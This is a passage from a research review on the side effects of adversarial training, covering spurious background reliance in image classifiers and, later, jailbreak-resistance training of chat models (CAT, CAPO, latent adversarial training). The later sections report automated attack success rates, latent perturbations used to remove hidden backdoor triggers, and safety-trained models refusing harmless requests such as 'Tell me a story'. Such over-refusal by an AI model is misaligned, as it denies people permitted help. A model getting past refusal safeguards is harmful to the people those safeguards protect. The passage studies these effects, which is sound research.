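Adversarial training at these budgets lowered accuracy on the original images but raised it by about 9 to 16 points on the shrunk ones, with the same classes and networks. Salman and colleagues took this as supporting, but not conclusive, evidence for their explanation.

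The frequency explanation accounts for the same result slightly differently. Shrinking and enlarging an image blurs it, and adversarially trained networks withstand most kinds of blur better than standard ones. When the pet photographs were shrunk, the standard network lost 37 points, while the network trained at a budget of 3 lost only 13. On this view, much of the gain on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is robustness to blur and has little to do with the tasks being new. The results for full training also fit this explanation, because the advantage disappeared when the whole network could adapt to the shrunk pet images. The standard version reached 82.34% and the version trained at a budget of 3 reached 81.87%.

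Accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to performance on a new task because any feature that works on ImageNet photographs raises it, including very fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that networks could reach more than 50% accuracy on ImageNet from high-frequency patterns that people can hardly see. A network that gives up such patterns will lose accuracy on ImageNet. But if the new task's images are blurry, the patterns are missing anyway, and a network that learned to do without them gives the new last layer more useful features. The lost detail does matter for tasks such as telling similar birds apart in sharp photographs.

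## Reliance on backgrounds and other spurious features

A network that gives up fine detail has to rely more on what is left, which could be the object's shape or the background. Many training photographs of otters contain water, for example, so a network can classify them correctly by recognizing the water. It will then tend to fail on an otter on land. Water is a spurious feature of otter pictures because it often occurs with the label but doesn't determine it. Researchers call the features that do determine the label, such as the animal's body, core features.

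*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that adversarial training often increases reliance on spurious features. Some researchers have traced adversarial examples to such features, which would suggest the opposite effect. The paper's comparisons of standard and robust ImageNet networks gave fairly consistent results for ℓ2 budgets and mixed results for ℓ∞ budgets. Later theoretical work partly explains this difference, but its experiments use only artificial data.

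### A linear model with a limited attack budget

Moayeri and colleagues began with a linear model that predicts a number from several features. The true value is a weighted sum of the core features plus random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information once the core features are known. The ideal weights θ* are therefore zero on every spurious feature, and ordinary training with enough data finds them.

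An attacker can now change the features by any δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε. This moves the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker always pushes in the direction of the existing error, so the worst squared error is (|error| + ε‖θ‖_q)². Averaging this over normally distributed data gives the adversarial loss:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,\qquad \sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*)+\sigma_w^2$$

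Here σ_θ is the typical size of the error without an attack, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. The loss falls when the model is more accurate and when ‖θ‖_q is smaller. ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 attacker and the sum of the weights' absolute values for an ℓ∞ attacker.

A small example shows why the norm matters. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true value is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker's budget is 1. The table compares a model that uses only the core feature with one that splits its weight equally between the two. In the last row, the spurious feature is three times as large, so it needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect on the prediction.

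| Weights (core, spurious) | Error without attack | Largest shift, ℓ2 | Loss, ℓ2 | Largest shift, ℓ∞ | Loss, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.5, 0.17 (spurious feature three times as large) | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

An ℓ2 attacker has to split the budget between the two features. The most damaging attack moves each by 0.71, which shifts the second model's prediction by 0.71, compared with 1 for the first model. Using the spurious feature makes the second model less accurate without an attack, but the smaller shift makes it more accurate under attack. An ℓ∞ attacker can move both features by the full amount at once, so the second model is less accurate and no harder to attack.

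If the spurious feature is three times as large, a change of 1 is only a third as large relative to it, so relying on it helps against the ℓ∞ attacker too. In this example, putting some weight on the spurious feature lowers the ℓ∞ loss whenever its scale is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times that of the core feature. Against an ℓ2 attacker, it helps even when the two features have the same scale.

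Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with two core and three spurious features. The spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the ℓ2 budget. With an ℓ∞ budget, it grew only after they enlarged the spurious features. They then changed the correlations at random to simulate a new kind of data. Performance dropped more in models that used all the features than in models restricted to the core ones.

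*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) derived a formula matching this result for finite training sets. It showed that ℓ∞ adversarial training behaves much like the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero, while ℓ2 training behaves much like ridge regression, which tends to share weight among correlated features. On data from 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ training and the lasso produced almost indistinguishable weights.

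The linear model describes photographs only loosely. It assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is roughly true of an object and its background but not of an object's shape and colour. It also does not define the scale of a background, so the ℓ∞ prediction is hard to check.

### Tests with swapped backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues had trained with a single recipe. They compared twenty robust networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 at five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255, with a standard network of each size. When paired in order of budget, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks had similar clean accuracy, so differences between the norms are unlikely to come from accuracy alone.

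One test used ImageNet-9, which sorts some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. In one version, each object has a background from another image of the same class. In a second version, the background comes from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Both versions are edited, so any damage from cutting and pasting affects both.

Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger background gap than the standard network of the same size, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did, about what we would expect if ℓ∞ training had no consistent effect. Some differences were large. The ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

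Waterbirds, another artificial dataset, places cut-out birds on photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell land birds from water birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but in half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new last layer on top of each network's fixed features. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched images than the standard network did. In both tests, the gap generally widened as the budget grew.

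The linear model may not explain Waterbirds, because the last layer was trained without an attacker. Salman and colleagues found that the fixed features of networks trained at large perturbation budgets were worse for telling bird species apart. If the features describe the bird less well, a new last layer is likely to rely more on a background that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. Adversarial training would then increase reliance on the background by weakening the bird features, even if it did not strengthen the background features.

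Two further tests left the backgrounds in place and added noise separately to the object and the background. If noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise on the background, the network depends mainly on the object. On RIVAL10, a ten-class dataset, dependence on the object fell as the budget rose under both norms. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all thousand ImageNet classes, it fell only with ℓ2 training. Moayeri and colleagues conjectured that the difference comes from how large a change is needed to make a background fit a wrong class. With a thousand classes, a small change may be enough, whereas ten classes tend to have very different backgrounds. They did not measure the size of these changes.

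Five more ℓ2-trained networks, including a DenseNet and a VGG, showed the same pattern. At an ℓ2 budget of 5, the widest ResNet-50 had a background gap 50% larger than that of its standard counterpart. Some ℓ∞-trained versions of the wide network, however, had smaller gaps than the standard one. Moayeri and colleagues noted that a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose, but acknowledged that their theory could not explain a real reduction in the gap.

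They also tested whether a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images after tinting most images from five classes redder and most from the other five greener. When the test images had the same tints, a more reliable tint raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised clean accuracy. The tint changed one colour channel by a quarter of the full brightness range, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so it was a large-scale feature in the sense of the linear model.

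### Allowing for lower accuracy

Robust networks are less accurate in general, which could explain some of these results without any effect specific to backgrounds. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided accuracy on ObjectNet by accuracy on ImageNet. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of household objects that workers took in people's homes, in unusual settings and from unusual angles. The ratio was lower for robust networks than for standard ones. The same ratio for ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur affect object and background alike, was roughly constant. They concluded that adversarial training does particular harm when spurious correlations no longer hold.

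The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy is a weak control, however, because less accurate standard networks may also have lower ratios. Suppose every standard network scored 40 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. A network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet would keep 47% of its accuracy, while one with 56% would keep 29%. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so a low score isn't necessarily due to the background.

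The absolute background gaps need a similar check, even though they do not depend on a ratio. Among the 326 models in Hesse and colleagues' comparison, less accurate ones tended to have larger background gaps regardless of how they were trained. Adversarially trained networks should therefore be compared with standard networks of the same architecture and the same reduced accuracy. In Hesse and colleagues' matched pairs, the average gap was about 6 points with standard training and 7 with adversarial training, a difference that was not statistically significant. The adversarially trained models in these pairs relied much less on texture, another cue that researchers often treat as spurious. This broadly fits the scale argument, because texture is mostly fine detail, which small perturbations can erase.

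In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used a better control for accuracy and no edited images. They looked for network units that responded to spurious features, such as water for the class "otter", and had people check what each unit detected. They found at least one such feature for 357 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each of these classes, they ranked the images by how strongly the spurious units responded, then compared accuracy on the ten highest and ten lowest validation images.

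All 89 models in the study were less accurate on the images without the spurious features, typically by 10% to 30%. Accuracy on the images with these features predicted accuracy on the others well, but adversarially trained models were less accurate on the others than this trend predicted. This supports the earlier results on unedited photographs. But the network that supplied the units was a ResNet-50 with ℓ2 adversarial training. The rankings may therefore favour the spurious features that such networks use most, which would make adversarially trained models look worse.

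The training data mattered more than the training method. The gap's variance was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. For five models, including an adversarially trained one, retraining only the last layer on images without the spurious features cut the gap to below 5% and lowered overall accuracy by 1% to 3%. This suggests that adversarially trained networks still have usable core features even when they rely too much on spurious ones.

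### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

In Moayeri and colleagues' linear model, ordinary training puts no weight on spurious features, so adversarial training can only keep their weight at zero or increase it. Real networks, however, rely on backgrounds even after ordinary training. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a classification task in which ordinary training also leads to reliance on spurious features, and finds that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce that reliance.

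Their task has two classes and two features. The core feature always belongs to the right class but is noisy, so it sometimes looks like the wrong one. The spurious feature belongs to the right class in a fraction ζ of the training examples. Each feature's separability is high when its values for the two classes are far apart relative to the noise. Even an ideal classifier uses the spurious feature here, because it helps when the core feature is unclear.

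Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang, Pan and Wang replaced it with a two-stage proxy:

1. Train a linear classifier on the original data.
2. Use that classifier's gradient to move every training example once, by the full budget, towards the wrong class.
3. Train a second classifier on the moved examples.
4. Test both classifiers on unaltered examples in which the spurious feature is right only half the time.

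If the second classifier does better in the last step, the perturbations have reduced reliance on the spurious feature. ℓ2 perturbations produced no consistent gains. ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy over a wide range of separabilities when the bias was moderate (ζ not too close to 1), but when the bias was severe, they raised it only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. Both kinds of perturbation lowered accuracy when the bias was severe and the spurious feature was easier to separate.

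Their formula for the second classifier helps explain this. When the noise is the same for both features, an ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts the same amount from each weight. Suppose the first classifier has a weight of 2 on the core feature and 1 on the spurious feature, and the perturbation subtracts 0.2. The weights become 1.8 and 0.8, so the spurious weight falls from 50% to 44% of the core weight. If the original weights are 1 and 2, they become 0.8 and 1.8, and the classifier relies relatively more on the spurious feature. A moderate bias helps because it keeps the original spurious weight small.

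An ℓ2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it shrinks both weights by about the same percentage and leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. Under either norm, the perturbation also brings the two classes closer together, which makes the core feature less decisive and generally pushes the second classifier towards the spurious feature. No other effect offsets this push under ℓ2.

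In both theories, ℓ2 training tends to increase reliance on spurious features, and ℓ∞ training does so when those features are the stronger ones. In the newer theory, ℓ∞ training can reduce this reliance in other cases, which may account for the wide-network results that Moayeri and colleagues could not explain.

The proxy differs from real adversarial training in important ways, since its attack targets a fixed, non-robust classifier, takes a single step and never adapts. The calculations also describe very weak attacks, with a perturbation budget of only 0.01 and class means between 0.5 and 3. Wang, Pan and Wang found a similar pattern when they ran adversarial training with a fresh perturbation at every step, but again with a linear classifier and two artificial features. They did not test photographs because they had no good way to measure or adjust how separable the features in them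 were.

### Perturbations that target the background

Invariant learning targets spurious features directly. It uses training data from several environments, such as photographs of animals on grass and on snow, and looks for features that predict the label the same way in all of them. In the best-known method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), the same final classifier must be the best for every environment. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with adversarial training and proposes a method between the two.

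Their method, domain-wise adversarial training, uses one perturbation for all the images in an environment instead of a separate one for each image. For small budgets, each kind of adversarial training is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\text{separate perturbations: }\ \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x L\big\|\qquad\qquad \text{shared perturbation: }\ \varepsilon\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x L\,\big\|$$

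The first penalty is the average length of the input gradients, and the second is the length of their average. Suppose the gradients for two photographs share a background part of length 1 and have opposite object parts of length 3, at right angles to the background part. Each gradient has a length of about 3.2, so the first penalty falls mostly on the object parts. The object parts cancel in the average, so the second penalty falls only on the background part. Xin and colleagues also proved that the penalty used in practice for IRM is closely related to a reweighted version of the second penalty.

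The methods were tested on two tasks in which a spurious correlation changes and two in which the style or location of the images changes. The first two are Coloured MNIST, which has digits whose colour correlates with the label, and NICO, which has objects in different contexts. The other two are PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita, which has pictures from wildlife cameras in different places.

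| Training | Coloured MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, separate perturbations | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, shared perturbation | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

Ordinary adversarial training did slightly worse than standard training on both tasks with a changing correlation, as Moayeri and colleagues would predict. But the differences are small, and the one on NICO is within the reported uncertainty. Xin and colleagues searched for a good ℓ2 budget on each task, so the figures do not show how an arbitrary or large budget would perform.

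The shared perturbation's large gain on Coloured MNIST depends on choosing the final model with data from the test environment, which would not normally be available. When the model was chosen using only training environments, standard training scored 52.0% and the shared perturbation 52.1%. Both had an accuracy of about 10% in the environment where colour usually indicates the wrong label, so both still relied on colour. In a separate test with the swapped ImageNet backgrounds, the shared perturbation reached 72.6% accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 71.9% for standard training. Aiming perturbations at the background is a reasonable idea, but these gains are too small or too dependent on how the model was chosen to show that it works well.

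### Conditions to test on real images

ℓ2 adversarial training at large budgets probably makes ImageNet networks rely more on backgrounds. The effect of ℓ∞ training should depend on how reliably the background predicts the label and how easily a network can recognize the object compared with the background. In Waterbirds, backgrounds strongly predict the label and are probably easy to tell apart, so both theories would predict harm. Six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks had larger gaps, which only weakly supports this prediction.

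Researchers could vary these conditions with the same cut-and-paste method, making the background match the bird in 60%, 80% or 95% of training images and shrinking or blurring the bird to make it harder to recognize. They could estimate separability by training one network on birds without backgrounds and another on backgrounds without birds. They would then train standard and robust networks of the same architecture from scratch on each version of the training set, at several ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, and test them on images in which the background is uninformative.

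The comparison should also include standard networks that are less accurate because they were trained on fewer images or stopped early. If these networks had the same background gaps as equally accurate robust networks, the lower accuracy would be enough to explain the gaps. If Wang, Pan and Wang are right, ℓ∞ training should narrow the gap when the match is 60% and widen it when the match is 95% and the birds are hard to recognize.

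## Adversarial training of language models

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255, but text consists of separate words or word fragments, called tokens, which cannot be changed by such small amounts. Researchers instead replace words with similar words, alter the embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens), or alter the model's internal activations.

The side effects vary with the kind of perturbation and the purpose of the training. Text classifiers trained to resist word substitutions became less accurate on ordinary text, just as image classifiers usually lose accuracy on ordinary images after adversarial training. Language models trained with tiny changes to their embeddings became more accurate. Chat models trained adversarially to refuse harmful requests usually lose a little general ability, and some also refuse harmless requests. The main chat-model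 experiments did not measure calibration.

### Word substitutions

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) trained small classifiers on two tasks. One was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The other, from the SNLI dataset, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could replace every word with any of up to eight similar words, such as "movies" for "films". The median review had 10³¹ possible versions.

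Searching for the worst version at every training step would have been too slow, so they calculated the range of values that each number the network computes could take under any allowed substitution. This is not adversarial training in the strict sense. Suppose the first number in a word's embedding is 0.2 for "films" and 0.5 for "movies". Its range is 0.2 to 0.5, and multiplying by a weight of −2 turns this into −1.0 to −0.4. Carrying these ranges through every layer gives an upper limit on the loss, which training reduces along with the ordinary loss. If the limit is low enough, no combination of allowed substitutions can change the answer.

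For a convolutional network on IMDB, this raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 75.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, a simpler network's accuracy under attack rose from 40.5% to 75.0%, and its clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%.

The robust IMDB network correctly classified only 86% of its training reviews, a lower accuracy than the standard network achieved on new reviews. Making it deeper or wider did not help. One possible reason is that the calculated ranges include combinations of values that no real word has, so the network has to resist impossible attacks. Jia and colleagues thought that tighter ranges or better optimization might recover some of the accuracy.

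They also looked at reviews that a network classified correctly until the attack changed its answer. The standard network had originally been more than 70% confident in 92% of these cases, compared with 14% for the robust network. This resembles the lower confidence of robust image classifiers, but it is weak evidence about calibration because the two groups of reviews are very different. The attack succeeded on nearly every review the standard network had classified correctly, but on only a small share for the robust network, presumably those closest to the decision boundary.

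### Small changes to embeddings

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, used adversarial training to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than to defend against attacks. They took BERT and RoBERTa, language models already trained to fill in missing words, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) for particular tasks. During fine-tuning, they moved the embeddings a short distance in the direction that raised the loss, repeated this a few times, and updated the model with the average gradient from all the perturbed copies.

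Adversarial training raised the smaller BERT model's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Across five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, the larger RoBERTa model's median score rose from 85.6 to 88.1 on RTE, a sentence-inference task, and from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Adversarial training also made the models less sensitive to small embedding changes. On the three tasks where this was measured, the increase in loss that these changes could cause was 41% to 77% smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning.

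Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, came closer to a matched pair of models trained from scratch. They trained two BERT models on Wikipedia for a million steps each, one in the ordinary way and one with embedding perturbations in the second half. Because perturbed steps take longer, they also trained an ordinary model for 1.6 million steps, about as long as the adversarial run took. They then fine-tuned all three models in the ordinary way.

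| Training on Wikipedia | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 | 39.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial in the second half, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 | 44.0 |

SQuAD tests reading comprehension, MNLI tests inference between sentences, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the ending that best continues a passage, with wrong endings chosen to fool language models. Longer ordinary training accounts for about half of the gain on SQuAD 1.1 but less than a fifth of the gain on HellaSwag.

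The adversarial version was also better at finding names, such as those of genes and diseases, in biomedical text, which is quite unlike most of Wikipedia. It scored 0.8 to 2.3 points higher on three datasets than the ordinary model trained for a million steps. Liu and colleagues did not report the longer-trained model's scores on these datasets, so some of the gain may come from extra training time.

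### Why accuracy rose instead of falling

The size of the perturbations is the most obvious difference. Liu and colleagues let each embedding value change by at most 0.00001, which is presumably far too little to turn one word into another. The attacker in Jia and colleagues' experiment could replace every word at once. Image classifiers also lose little accuracy when trained with very small perturbations, and the theorem that accuracy and robustness must conflict applies only to larger ones.

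The effect of adversarial training on accuracy may also depend on the amount of labelled data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy when they had few training images. Many GLUE tasks have only a few thousand examples, and two of these, RTE and CoLA, had the largest gains in Zhu and colleagues' RoBERTa experiments. Three tasks with more than 100,000 examples each gained 0.4 points or less. But one task with only 3,700 examples gained just 0.7 points.

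Liu and colleagues proposed two further explanations. First, their method learns from unlabelled text, whereas most studies that found a conflict used labelled data. As in TRADES, their loss compares the outputs on the original and perturbed text instead of requiring one correct answer, which suits filling in a missing word because several words may fit. Second, they suggested that changes to embeddings stay closer to realistic inputs than changes to pixels do. This is less convincing, because almost any change to an embedding produces a vector that matches no word.

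None of these experiments varied the perturbation budget ε from very small values up to the distance between neighbouring words. Doing so on one model would show whether the gain in accuracy turns into a loss as ε grows.

### Chat models and continuous attacks

Chat models can refuse many harmful requests, but attackers can often get around the refusals, so adversarial training for these models aims to make refusals more reliable. An early method, R2D2, generated text attacks during training, which took a great deal of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturbed the embeddings instead in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, which took less than 1/299 of the computation.

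Their main method, CAT, uses a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. It first finds the perturbation δ, within the budget, that makes the harmful reply most likely. Leaving out the weights on the terms, it then minimizes

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third trains the model on an ordinary request x_u and a good answer y_u, because without this term the model may learn to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues also limited the influence of the second term, because models stopped answering harmless requests when it dominated. A variant called CAPO doesn't use ordinary conversations and instead discourages the model from moving too far from its original probabilities.

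*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the same combination of an adversarial loss and a utility loss, so the basic approach is still in use.

The table compares chat models before and after this training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. MT-Bench scores a model's conversational replies out of 10. The last two columns show results on 40 harmless requests, such as asking for a story, and 40 harmful ones under a standard automated attack.

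| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 38.9% | 5.76 | 100% | 70% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 38.3% | 4.64 | 100% | 5% |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 37.5% | 4.58 | 100% | 17.5% |
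| Mistral-7B | Original | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 43.2% | 6.27 | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 43.0% | 6.04 | 95% | 5% |

MMLU scores fell by at most 3.6 points, but conversation ratings fell more noticeably, by about a fifth for Gemma. Most models still answered nearly all the harmless requests, but Phi-3-mini trained with CAT refused about a third of them.

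These losses include the effects of both the attacks and further fine-tuning. To separate the two, Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO fine-tuning on two models without any attacks. The next table shows the change from the original model, in percentage points. The two ARC columns show results on school science questions.

| Model and fine-tuning | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Successful attacks |
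|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, no attacks | −0.1 | +9.4 | +10.7 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-2B, with attacks | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 | −52.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, no attacks | −4.1 | −2.1 | −5.9 | +2.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, with attacks | −2.2 | +0.5 | −5.3 | −25.0 |

Fine-tuning without attacks barely improved robustness, so the attacks were responsible for that gain. Their effect on general ability was inconsistent. Gemma scored 12 to 15 points lower on the science questions when fine-tuned with attacks than without them, a far larger drop than in the comparison with the original model. Phi-3-mini scored slightly higher on all three tests with attacks than without them. Xhonneux and colleagues did not report conversation ratings or refusals of harmless requests for the versions trained without attacks, so it is unclear how much the attacks contributed to those side effects.

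They also trained seven Gemma models with different settings and found a clear trade-off between robustness and MMLU scores. Some models were highly robust but useless on MMLU, while others were less robust but scored slightly higher on MMLU than the original model. These models cannot be used to show how the effects vary with the perturbation budget ε, because the paper's main text associates larger budgets with more robustness and lower MMLU scores, while an appendix describes the opposite.

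### Perturbing internal activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed a chat model's embeddings and its activations at four depths in the network. They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing them might help remove the mechanisms behind an unwanted behaviour. As in CAT, the perturbations made a harmful reply more likely, and they trained the model to refuse anyway.

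They also gave Llama-3-8B the same kind of refusal training without perturbations, which provides a useful comparison. The last column shows the average success rate across six types of attack.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 8.39 | 100% | 19.6% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 8.36 | 100% | 6.0% |
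| Refusal training with perturbations | 61.3% | 8.29 | 99.8% | 1.8% |

The perturbations lowered the MMLU score by about 2.6 points and had almost no effect on conversation ratings or harmless requests. These side effects were small partly because Sheshadri and colleagues penalized the model whenever its predictions on ordinary conversations moved away from the original model's. Such a penalty would probably preserve much of the original calibration too.

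They also used latent perturbations to remove hidden triggers for bad behaviour and to make models forget specific knowledge. Adding the perturbations lowered MMLU scores by less than one point for trigger removal, and by between one and two points for two of the forgetting methods.

### Refusal of harmless requests

A model can resist every harmful request by refusing everything, so researchers have to check how it handles harmless ones. Standard benchmarks can miss these unnecessary refusals. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that indicate a conversation, and a model may refuse questions only when those markers are present. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the template, an adversarially trained version of Zephyr-7B refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while the original refused none. A model trained with R2D2 refused 308.

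The R2D2 model also refused 57.5% of the 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked more politely. The harmful requests in its training data tended to be blunt commands, so the model had apparently learned to treat bluntness, a spurious feature, as a sign of harm.

The choice of harmless training examples strongly affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models refused many harmless requests after safety training that included a general collection of instructions. They refused far fewer when the harmless examples were built from the innocent parts of the harmful training requests, even when there were far fewer examples. The training in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly includes 200 safe requests that look harmful, along with 4,500 general ones.

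In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2-7B, refusals of harmless requests also seem to come more from the training data than from the attacks. The original model answered 97.6% of harmless requests, and ordinary refusal training lowered this to 93.6%. The version trained with embedding perturbations answered 94.4%, and the version trained with both embedding and latent perturbations answered 96.2%. These differences are within the margin of error, but they give no sign that perturbations increase refusals.

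Results are similar for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. *AdvChain* (2025) trains models on examples of reasoning that goes wrong and then recovers. These models refused fewer harmless requests than models given conventional safety training, and their scores on two mathematics tests and a programming test changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points. But the examples were prepared before training rather than generated against the model as it trained, so this is not adversarial training in the usual sense.

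*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.03 between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones across 21 chat models. This suggests the two need not go together, but the models are not matched pairs.

### Changes inside the model

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original chat model, one trained with embedding perturbations and one with latent perturbations. They gave each version 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and subtracted the activations for one request in each pair from those for the other. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences.

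| Version of Llama-2-7B | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| Latent perturbations | 54% | 20% |

Latent perturbations concentrated about three-quarters of the variation in two directions, whereas embedding perturbations left the structure mostly unchanged. The effect therefore seems to depend on where researchers apply the perturbation.

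A more concentrated difference could be easier to study, but it does not necessarily make the model easier to understand. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that they were unsure what the directions meant. The harmful and harmless requests came from separate collections and may differ in style as well as harmfulness, so the directions may partly reflect style. The experiment also covers only one chat model and lacks a comparison version fine-tuned on the same data without perturbations.

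### Confidence in words and in probabilities

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in two ways. Token-level confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. Verbal confidence is what the model states when someone asks how sure it is.

A before-and-after comparison of either kind needs a control, because ordinary fine-tuning can change calibration on its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that token probabilities are generally well calibrated after a model's initial training but much less so after the further training that turns it into a chat model. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found mixed results at first, but consistent harm under stricter conditions. The size of the change depended heavily on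 the measure used. Poor calibration in an adversarially trained chat model could therefore come from the fine-tuning rather than the attacks.

Neither Xhonneux and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues measured calibration. Image classifiers seem to become underconfident when trained on attacked images, but these chat models may not, because they see attacks only on harmful requests. The right response to those requests is always to refuse, so there is no clear reason for the models to become less sure about history or chemistry. Their calibration might still worsen, since adversarial training does not explicitly enforce it, as Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) point out in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*.

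The closest positive evidence comes from text classifiers. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT so that its outputs changed smoothly between training examples and were uncertain on unrealistic inputs. On six datasets, this gave lower expected calibration error and better detection of unfamiliar text than earlier methods. Smoothing outputs between examples has a similar purpose to embedding perturbations, but these results do not show that adversarial training would have the same effect.

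Miscalibration can also make a model look more robust than it is, as the title of *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) indicates. Croce and Hein gave the example of image classifiers, where extreme confidence causes gradient masking. Tests of calibration in robust language models should therefore include attacks that do not depend on gradients.

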